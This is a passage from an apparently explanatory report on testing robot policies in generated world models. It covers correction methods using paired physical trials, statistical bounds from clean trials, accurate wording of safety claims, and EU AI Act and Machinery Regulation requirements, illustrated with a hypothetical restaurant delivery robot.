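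These scores call for some caution. Yang and colleagues inferred from basic physics that the altered actions would fail, but did not run them on a robot. Most of the scores match a whole number of cases out of 39, so each probably comes from a small set. Wan 2.1 had the best score but completed only 58% of tasks under normal instructions, so some of the failures it "preserved" may have been ordinary mistakes.

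Optimism bias distorts success rates most when a policy is poor. *DreamTrue* compares world models with a physics simulator on three two-armed tasks. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the baseline predictions roughly followed this line, where $x$ is the policy's success rate in the simulator:

$$\text{predicted success} = 0.919x + 0.087$$

The world model sometimes shows a completed task after a failed grasp, so it overestimates weak policies more than strong ones. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time would appear to succeed 91% of the time, while one that succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed 18%. The paper's own model reduced the average error from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points.

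A world model can also predict the right number of failures but the wrong kind. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, give the example of a robot collecting laundry. In the reference run it picked up the cloth and dropped it, while in the generated run it tried to grasp the basket. Both count as failures, but a developer who watched only the generated run would try to fix the policy's choice of target instead of its grip.

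### One engine for both jobs

Companies have commercial reasons to use one system for training and testing. World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026) describes an engine that uses generated environments to reconstruct a real task as an interactive simulation. Developers can train a policy in the simulation, search for conditions in which it fails, generate more training data for those conditions, and repeat before returning to the robot.

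World Labs tested the engine on a task in which a two-armed robot passes a cube from one arm to the other. It ran each version of the policy through 2,000 simulated trials and 100 physical ones, half with the cube in positions outside the range used in training. According to the company, the policies ranked in the same order in simulation as on the physical robot, and they succeeded and failed in similar regions. The company argues that a simulation can be useful without matching real success rates exactly, as long as it leads developers to the same decisions.

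The physical trials test the engine against the real world, not only against itself. But the post gives no correlation in its text, and 100 trials can establish only a rough ranking, because the measured difference between two policies that each succeed about half the time could be off by 14 percentage points in either direction. The new conditions also changed only the cube's position, which would not reveal an error in how the engine handles, for example, the friction of a wet cube.

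*SimFoundry* (2026) also describes a single system that builds scenes for both training and evaluation. Across seven tasks and five types of policy, its simulated results had an average correlation of 0.911 with results on physical robots. Policies trained on its varied scenes performed better on real robots. Using the same engine for training and evaluation can therefore work well in conditions where physical trials have checked it.

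It can be hard to tell from outside how much two tools share. GigaAI has published a data engine (GigaWorld-0), a policy trained on its output (GigaBrain-0), and now a test world (GigaWorld-1) whose benchmark includes attempts by GigaBrain policies. The similar names do not establish that the data engine and the test world share weights or recordings. A provenance record for each would show whether they do.

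### Correcting the result with paired trials

Developers can estimate a test world's average error by running some trials twice, once on the robot and once in the generated world, from matching starting conditions. If $f$ is a generated result and $Y$ a real one, the corrected success rate is:

$$\hat{\mu} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j}_{\text{generated trials}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)}_{\text{correction from pairs}}$$

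Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of 1,000 generated trials. In 50 separate pairs, it succeeds 70% of the time on the robot and 88% of the time in the generated world. The corrected estimate is:

$$0.90 + (0.70 - 0.88) = 0.72$$

The 1,000 generated trials alone would give a 95% interval of about 88% to 92%, which is narrow but centred on the wrong value. The interval for the corrected estimate depends on how many of the 50 pairs have matching results. At best, 41 pairs match and the margin is about 11 percentage points either way. At worst, only 29 match and the margin is about 17 points. The 50 physical trials alone have a margin of about 13 points, so adding generated results can make the estimate less precise.

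Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, developed this approach into a method called SureSim. It computes intervals that remain valid for small samples, which the simple approximation above does not guarantee. They tested it with a physics simulator, using 60 pairs and hundreds of extra simulated trials:

| Policy and test | Correlation between real and simulated results | Physical trials saved |
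|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, varied objects | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier starting positions | About −0.05 | None |

For the diffusion policy, the average width of the interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16. More simulation could narrow it only up to a point, because the number of pairs limits the precision of the correction. In the third test, the simulator could not predict the small differences in real performance, so it did not help.

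Saving a quarter is worthwhile, but it is far from replacing the robot. Badithela and colleagues suggest trying the method with video models, which are easier to set up for new scenes. It is not yet known whether those would save as much.

### Why the correction does not carry over

SureSim's guarantee requires the developers to choose the paired trials at random from the whole range of conditions that the estimate covers. If they run pairs only in tested conditions and apply the correction to untested ones, the expected error of the estimate is:

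$$\text{error} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tested}}[Y - f] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{untested}}[Y - f]$$

The error is zero only if the generated world is wrong by the same amount in both sets of conditions. Developers cannot check this without physical trials in the untested conditions.

Ctrl-World's results show that a correction measured on one task can fail badly on another. In the pick-and-place task, the real success rate was 15 percentage points above the generated one for all three policies. In the laptop task, π0.5 succeeded in 5% of generated trials, so adding 15 points would give an estimate of 20%, but it succeeded in 70% of trials on the robot.

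In that case the corrected estimate was too low, but it can also be too high. Zhang and colleagues looked for small changes to a scene, such as moving a basket, that made a policy much less successful in a reference simulator, then made the same changes in seven world models. In the RoboTwin tests, the world models underestimated the change in success rate in 95.2% of cases. A correction measured before such a change would leave the estimate afterwards too high.

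The restaurant company could run its 50 pairs on dry floors and find that the generated world overstates success by 18 percentage points. If the policy then succeeded in 88% of generated trials on wet floors, the corrected estimate would be 70%. But if the generated world leaves out slipping, the real rate might be 40%. The interval around 70% would not account for this error, because the company calculated it from pairs on dry floors.

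### Keeping the test independent

The test world should come from a different generator than the data engine, and not from a later version of the engine or a model trained on its output. The same applies to supporting tools. WANDA used Google's Nano Banana Pro to clean up the backgrounds of its training scenes, and the Veo study used Google's Nano Banana to edit its test scenes. A developer who combined the two methods would have related image models shaping both the training and test scenes.

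**Compare the ancestors.** Two generators with different names may come from the same base model. With complete provenance records, developers can list what the policy and the test world have in common:

$$\text{Shared} = \text{Ancestors}(\text{policy}) \cap \text{Ancestors}(\text{test world})$$

A policy and the generated world used to test it can have the same errors if they share a generator or base model, and the same gaps if they share recordings, as with DROID. Undisclosed training data can hide this overlap, as it can in the search for leaked test sites.

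**Every group of conditions should include real pairs.** Two generators with separate ancestors can still share errors, because models from different companies can all have learned mainly from successful attempts. Physical trials can expose these shared errors. The restaurant company could divide its 72 conditions into six groups by surface and by whether a person is nearby. Ten pairs in each group would take 60 physical trials. The company should calculate the correction for each group separately, since a pooled average could hide a large error on wet floors if agreement on dry floors is good.

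Ten pairs can reveal only large errors. Even with the best agreement in the earlier example, the margin of error for one group would be about 24 points either way. A dummy can again stand in for the person, as long as the substitution is recorded.

The provenance record should include the test world's version and settings, the starting images, the judge, and whether the policy reacted to the generated images. Every reported success rate should state whether it comes from the robot or the generated world, so that readers don't have to guess, as they do with the 83.4% figure.

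When a policy fails in a generated world, developers can test that specific failure on the robot, with props if necessary, as the DeepMind team did with the scissors. When a policy succeeds but no real trials from that group of conditions have been paired with generated ones, the success could be due to an error in the generated world, so the condition stays on the unevaluated list.

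## Making a safety claim when some conditions are untested

The restaurant company still has 63 conditions on its unevaluated list, and its customers want to know whether the robot is safe. Because the training data includes images of wet floors, the company may be tempted to argue like this:

1. The generated training data showed wet floors.
2. The generator depicted them faithfully.
3. The policy learned from those clips.
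4. The robot is therefore safe on wet floors.

The conclusion would not follow even if the first three statements were true, because a policy can learn something from accurate clips and still perform badly. GR00T N1, for example, learned new behaviours from DreamGen's clips but scored below 50% on those behaviours.

### The evidence behind each step

To show that the data included wet floors, the company needs people's labels of what the clips depict, and it has these.

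A faithful clip must get both appearance and movement right. The company can check appearance by comparing generated puddles with photographs of real ones. To check movement, it would need to compare stopping distances in the clips with those in recordings of its robot braking on real wet tiles. It has no such recordings, and it knows that the wheel commands in its wet-floor clips came from dry floors.

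To show that the policy learned from the clips, the company would have to train a second policy without them and compare the two on a wet floor.

Checking the movement and checking the learning therefore both require a robot on a wet floor. If a company did both checks thoroughly, it would have tested the wet-floor condition and would not need to argue for safety without a test.

The argument can still help the company decide what to test. A policy that slows the robot when generated water appears is a better candidate for a wet-floor trial than one that does not.

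Engineers can extrapolate to untested conditions when they can calculate how those conditions compare with tested ones. A lift manufacturer does not try every combination of passengers before approving a lift for 600 kg, because it can calculate the strain on the cable and knows that 400 kg causes less of it than 600 kg. No similar calculation shows that a wet floor is easier for a learned policy than a floor it has already crossed.

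The company can get closer to the lift manufacturer's position by relying less on the policy for safety. Suppose a separate controller limits the robot's speed. Once the brakes are on, the robot slides a distance of about:

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction between the wheels and the floor, and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. If the coefficient on greasy wet tiles were 0.1, the robot would slide 51 cm from a speed of 1 m/s, but only 13 cm from 0.5 m/s. The company could defend a claim about sliding distance without knowing what the policy had learned. It would still have to measure the friction in real kitchens and show that something applies the brakes in time.

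### Completing a task and avoiding harm

Gao and colleagues define robustness as maintaining task performance when conditions change, and safety as keeping risks within stated limits. They assess the two separately because a robot delivering plates can fail without causing harm, for example by stopping halfway and waiting for help, or can deliver the plates but run over someone's foot on the way.

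The EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act). A 97% delivery success rate measures neither, because the failed 3% might all have ended in harmless stops while some of the successful deliveries might have injured people.

Observers should therefore record harmful events separately from task success. For the kitchen robot, these might include touching a person, dropping a load, leaving the permitted area and exceeding the speed limit. Observers should also record a harmful event whenever the safety operator steps in to prevent a collision, because otherwise a more alert operator would make the robot look safer.

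In the calculations below, a failure means a harmful event and a clean trial is one without any.

### What a run of clean trials establishes

If a robot's true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
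|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 180 | 1.7% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Ten clean trials are therefore compatible with a robot that causes harm in a quarter of its deliveries. Even the 1.7% bound for 180 clean trials is high, because at 100 deliveries a day that failure rate would mean more than one harmful event daily. The company would need 2,995 clean trials, or about 150 hours at three minutes each, to lower the bound to one in 1,000. A single failure in 180 trials would raise the bound from 1.7% to 2.6%.

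The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Twenty trials on one afternoon, with one robot in one kitchen, share a battery, a floor and perhaps a favorable camera position. The correction for related clips gives a rough estimate of the effect. If the 180 trials came from nine sessions of 20, with a correlation of 0.1 within each session, they would be equivalent to about 62 independent trials, and the bound would be 4.7%. Spreading the trials over several robots, kitchens and days reduces this problem.

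The bound also applies only to the version of the policy that the company tested.

### Averaging over the tested conditions

Suppose the company runs 20 clean trials in each of its nine tested conditions, 180 in total. The failure rates may differ between conditions, so it is not obvious that the company can pool the trials. For the average, it can. If $p_i$ is the failure rate in condition $i$ and $\bar{p}$ is the plain average of the nine rates, then:

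$$\prod_{i=1}^{9}(1-p_i)^{20} \le (1-\bar{p})^{180}$$

The left side is the chance of a clean record. For a given average, this chance is highest when all nine rates are equal, so the 1.7% bound on the average holds however the rates differ.

For any single condition, the bound is still 14%. Even if carrying pans at night caused harm in one delivery out of eight, a clean record in all nine conditions would not be very surprising.

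The 1.7% bound on the average delivery gives each tested condition equal weight. If plates in daylight made up half of all deliveries in the tested conditions, the bound would rise to 7%, because only 20 trials would cover half of those deliveries. The company could bring the bound back down to 1.7% by dividing the same 180 trials in proportion to use, with 90 for plates in daylight and about 11 for each of the other conditions.

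### Including the untested conditions

Now suppose the nine conditions make up 70% of real deliveries, in equal shares. If the company assumes nothing about the other 30%, it has to allow for harm in every one of those deliveries:

$$0.7 \times 1.65\% + 0.3 \times 100\% \approx 31\%$$

Nobody expects the robot to cause harm every time it meets an untested condition. The figure of 31% shows what the physical trials establish without help from any other evidence or judgement. Assumptions about the untested conditions can lower it:

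| Assumed failure rate in the untested conditions | Overall upper bound |
|---|---|
| No assumption | 31% |
| At most 50% | 16% |
| At most 10% | 4% |
| No higher than the bound for the tested conditions | 1.7% |

A company that advertises 180 clean trials without qualification invites buyers to make the last of these assumptions.

Anyone who quotes a lower figure has to defend the assumption behind it, and different people have the relevant evidence. An engineer who has measured friction on wet tiles can defend a limit on sliding distance. The team that runs the generator can confirm that the clips look wet, but this says little about the failure rate. The company's claim is easiest to defend for glasses on dry tiles, where it has to extrapolate least, but someone would still have to explain why glasses are no more likely than plates to slide off the tray. Results from a generated world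 cannot establish whether these assumptions hold, because a correction measured in tested conditions may be wrong in untested ones.

The 70% figure also needs to be justified. If it came from watching 200 deliveries, the true share of untested conditions could be 36% rather than 30%, which would raise the overall bound to about 37%. The share would also change with the season if the restaurant mops more often in winter.

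Another 1,000 clean trials in the same nine conditions would lower the bound only from 31.2% to 30.2%, while 60 clean trials chosen at random from real deliveries in the untested conditions would lower it to about 1.5%. For safety, the company should run the single-factor trials first.

The 60 trials are a random sample, so they could miss a rare condition such as wet tiles with a person nearby. The company should therefore report conditions with severe consequences separately, regardless of the average.

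### Wording the claim

A brochure might make this claim:

> Trained for wet floors and busy kitchens. No accidents in 180 tests.

Both sentences are true, but together they suggest that some of the tests took place on wet floors or in busy kitchens. A more accurate version would be:

> This version of the robot's policy made 180 test deliveries without a harmful event. We ran 20 tests in each of nine conditions, in which the robot carried plates, bowls or pans on dry tiles in daylight, evening or night lighting, with nobody within two metres. With 95% confidence, the average rate of harmful events across these nine conditions is below 1.7%. We have not tested the robot with glasses, on rubber mats, on wet tiles or near people. Our training data includes real recordings of glasses on dry tiles. For mats, wet tiles and people, the only images are generated ones, combined with movements we recorded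 on dry tiles in an empty kitchen. The data has no usable examples of wet tiles with a person nearby. The robot should not be used in any of these untested conditions.

The company should attach to the claim its definition of a harmful event, the dates and places of the tests, and the identifier of the policy version. With its exclusions, the claim covers only a robot that works after closing time, which may not be the product the company hoped to sell. If it isn't, the company needs more tests, because rewording the claim would not make the robot safer around people.

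Sales language can also have legal effects. The definition of "intended purpose" in Osborne Clarke's copy of the AI Act covers the conditions of use that a provider describes in its sales materials as well as in its instructions. So if a provider's brochure advertises a robot for use on wet floors, that use could become part of the robot's intended purpose even if the manual excludes it.

Research claims can mislead readers in similar ways. In *GigaWorld-0*, Ye and colleagues write that policies such as GigaBrain-0 perform better on physical robots "without any real-world interaction during training". But their paper on GigaBrain-0 reports that the policy's training data includes 1,182 hours that the company recorded on two types of its own robots, in places that included restaurants, warehouses and private homes. The training data also includes public collections of robot recordings.

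Both statements are true if "during training" means while a computer was adjusting the policy's parameters. Robots had made the recordings earlier, and none had to act during that time. But in that sense the phrase applies to any policy that learns only from stored recordings, and it doesn't show how much real data the policy needed. A reader could easily conclude that it needed none. A clearer version would be "trained on stored data, including 1,182 hours of our own robot recordings, public robot recordings and generated clips".

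### What EU law requires

The AI Act requires much of the information that a provenance record contains, at least for systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, developers must have suitable practices for handling the origin of their data, their assumptions about what the data represents, and any gaps that prevent compliance. The data must also be representative enough for the system's purpose and account for the setting where people will use the system. A developer whose only wet-floor data combines generated images with dry-floor motion would find it hard to meet these requirements without disclosing that.

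The documentation listed on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page must cover the provenance of the training data, how the developer obtained and selected it, and how the developer used pre-trained systems from other companies. It must also include test logs and reports, dated and signed by the people responsible.

Neither text mentions generated training data. A truthful account of the data's origin should identify any generated data, but a company could try to conceal it by writing "in-house robot recordings with augmentation" without explaining what the augmentation was.

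The Act addresses synthetic material elsewhere. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It allows developers to use sensitive personal data to detect bias only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate. The Act also requires providers of systems that generate images or video to mark the output as artificial. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to comply. This duty is the closest the Act comes to requiring labels on generated clips, but it applies to the generator's provider and does not oblige a robot developer to keep the mark in a training dataset.

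Another annex, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers what providers of general-purpose AI models must tell companies that build the models into their systems. The required information includes the type and provenance of the training data, so it could help fill in some of the entries marked "undisclosed". It is less clear whether a world foundation model counts as general-purpose, or whether using one to generate training clips counts as building it into a robot.

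### Dates and the exception for machinery

The Omnibus also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the Act where most requirements, including those on data and documentation, do not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add rules for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's requirements on data, documentation, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. These rules must apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission could use them to require developers to identify generated training data explicitly.

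The main provisions of the Machinery Regulation apply from 20 January 2027, according to *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* (Murphy, 2026). A robot maker could therefore have to meet the regulation's safety requirements for up to a year and a half before the regulation's counterpart to the AI Act's data rules takes effect.

The new rules may not cover every learned policy. An AI system in a machine is high-risk if it is a safety component and the machine needs a third-party assessment. The Omnibus defines a safety component as one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks, or one whose failure endangers people or property. A policy that only delivers dishes could meet the second part of this definition if nothing else keeps the robot from hitting people, because its failure would endanger them. This could be true even though delivering dishes might look like simple automation,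 which does not count as a safety function.

There is also a dispute about which machines need an outside assessment. The Machinery Regulation requires special procedures for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that four industry associations complained that the meaning was unsettled and asked for a delay of at least 24 months. The European Trade Union Confederation objected that independent assessment of such machines is crucial for safety. By March 2026, the associations had dropped the request without giving a reason. The wording matters for a policy that learned from data but stays fixed after sale, since it is debatable whether its behaviour is "self-evolving".

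The Omnibus may make it easier to try untested conditions legally, because it lets EU countries allow real-world trials of AI in machinery if they set detailed rules and safeguards. In a country that allows such trials, the kitchen company could use one to collect the random sample of deliveries that its claim lacks.

### Safety standards as models

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. One part covers the robot and the other covers the complete installation, because an arm that is harmless on its own may be dangerous once it holds a knife. The standard focuses on industrial settings, so it may not cover a robot in a restaurant, but the principle of assessing the robot together with its load and surroundings still applies.

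Vehicle standards address untested conditions more directly. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system cannot cope with a situation. It sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. In the kitchen, wet tiles with a person nearby would be a known, potentially hazardous scenario. Steam from a dishwasher would be an unknown one if nobody had thought to list it. Marking conditions as tested or untested helps only with known scenarios, so developers also need ways to discover unknown ones.

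ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles and includes guidance on managing datasets throughout their life. A robot developer could borrow this approach by writing safety requirements for a dataset before generating it. One could be that every wet-floor clip must include motion recorded on a wet floor, a requirement the redrawn kitchen clips would not have met.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, centers on a safety case, which is a structured argument that supports each claim with evidence. If the company wrote its four-step argument about wet floors in this form, an assessor could see which claims lacked physical evidence. The standard also calls for measurements during use to check whether the argument still holds.

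The published scope statements of these four standards do not mention generated training data. A developer who relies on one of them should check its detailed clauses. Whatever those clauses require, the developer should identify any generated data, because an assessor cannot judge the safety argument without knowing which data was generated.

### Restricting use

The company can reduce the share of untested conditions by keeping the robot out of them. A warning in the manual is not enough, because the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to remove hazards through design where they can, then add protective measures, and only then inform users about the remaining risks. Manufacturers must also plan for foreseeable misuse, such as staff who are short of time sending the robot across a wet floor.

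Some restrictions are easy to enforce, such as keeping the robot in mapped areas that have no rubber mats or running it only after closing time. For machines with self-evolving behaviour, the Regulation requires control systems to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space.

Wet floors are harder because they can appear anywhere. Suppose a detector stops the robot before 90% of deliveries in untested conditions. Such conditions would then make up 3 of every 73 deliveries that the robot attempts, and the overall bound would fall from 31% to:

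$$\frac{70 \times 1.65\% + 3 \times 100\%}{73} \approx 5.7\%$$

The company now needs evidence for the detector's 90% figure. If it trained the detector on the same generated puddles as the policy, the detector may miss real water for the same reason the policy does. The company can test the detector more safely than the policy by pushing the robot over wet tiles with its motors off and checking whether the detector responds. A wheel-slip sensor would provide a check that does not depend on generated images, but it would respond only once the robot had reached the water.

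Stopping can also cause harm, for example if the robot blocks a fire exit or someone carrying hot oil trips over it. The company has to test what happens after a stop as well.

### Monitoring for untested conditions

Once robots are in use, the company can record the lighting, surface, load and people present for each delivery and compare them with its list of tested conditions. Twenty robots each making 100 deliveries a day would encounter a condition present in one of every 500 deliveries about four times a day, so monitoring can quickly reveal conditions that a few hundred trials would probably miss.

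Many monitoring systems raise an alarm when camera images look unlike the training data. Generated data can disable this protection. If the training set includes thousands of redrawn wet floors, the monitor will not raise an alarm for a real wet floor, even though the policy has never been tested on one. The company should therefore compare new images with those from its physical tests. The monitor would then correctly raise an alarm for wet floors, mats and people.

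Deliveries in normal use can provide further evidence, but only if someone would have noticed a failure. A lack of complaints does not show that the robot never touched anyone. The company could check a random sample of recordings for unreported contacts and ask staff to report near misses.

It should also act on events that fall short of a serious incident, which the AI Act defines to include death, serious harm to health, and serious damage to property. For example, it could suspend deliveries at a site after two unexplained wheel slips in a week. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans under the AI Act, including a voluntary template.

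For software-based safety systems in machines with self-evolving behaviour, the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to keep data on safety-related decisions for one year, but only so that they can demonstrate compliance to authorities. This data may not be enough for a company that wants to learn from near misses, so it should plan separate records.

### Reopening the claim after a generator fault

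If the company discovers months after the sale that its generator often made people vanish as the robot approached, it can search the provenance record for the affected clips and the policies trained on them. It then has to find the robots that run those policies. The Machinery Regulation helps because it requires machines to identify the software they need to operate safely.

The 180 physical trials remain valid for the policy tested in them, since a fault in the training data does not change what the robot did. But the company has to withdraw any statement that relied on the faulty clips, including its count of conditions covered by generated clips and any assumption about failure rates near people. It also has to withdraw any detector trained on the faulty clips.

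The company then has two main options. It can keep the policy and narrow the permitted use, so the test results still apply. Or it can remove the clips and retrain, which may make the robot better around people, but the new policy will have had no physical trials. To claim the 1.7% bound again without further assumptions, the company would need another 180 clean trials. If it ran only five trials in each condition, 45 in total, and all were clean, they would support a bound of only 6.4% without relying on the old results.

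Retraining may also require a new legal assessment. Under the AI Act, a change made after sale is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. This definition does not apply directly to machinery, but it gives the company a reason to describe in advance how it would replace faulty data and which tests it would repeat.

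In the meantime, the company should tell restaurants which conditions are affected and restrict the robots remotely if it can. If it does not yet know which policies were trained on the faulty clips, it should treat every policy that could have been trained on them as affected.
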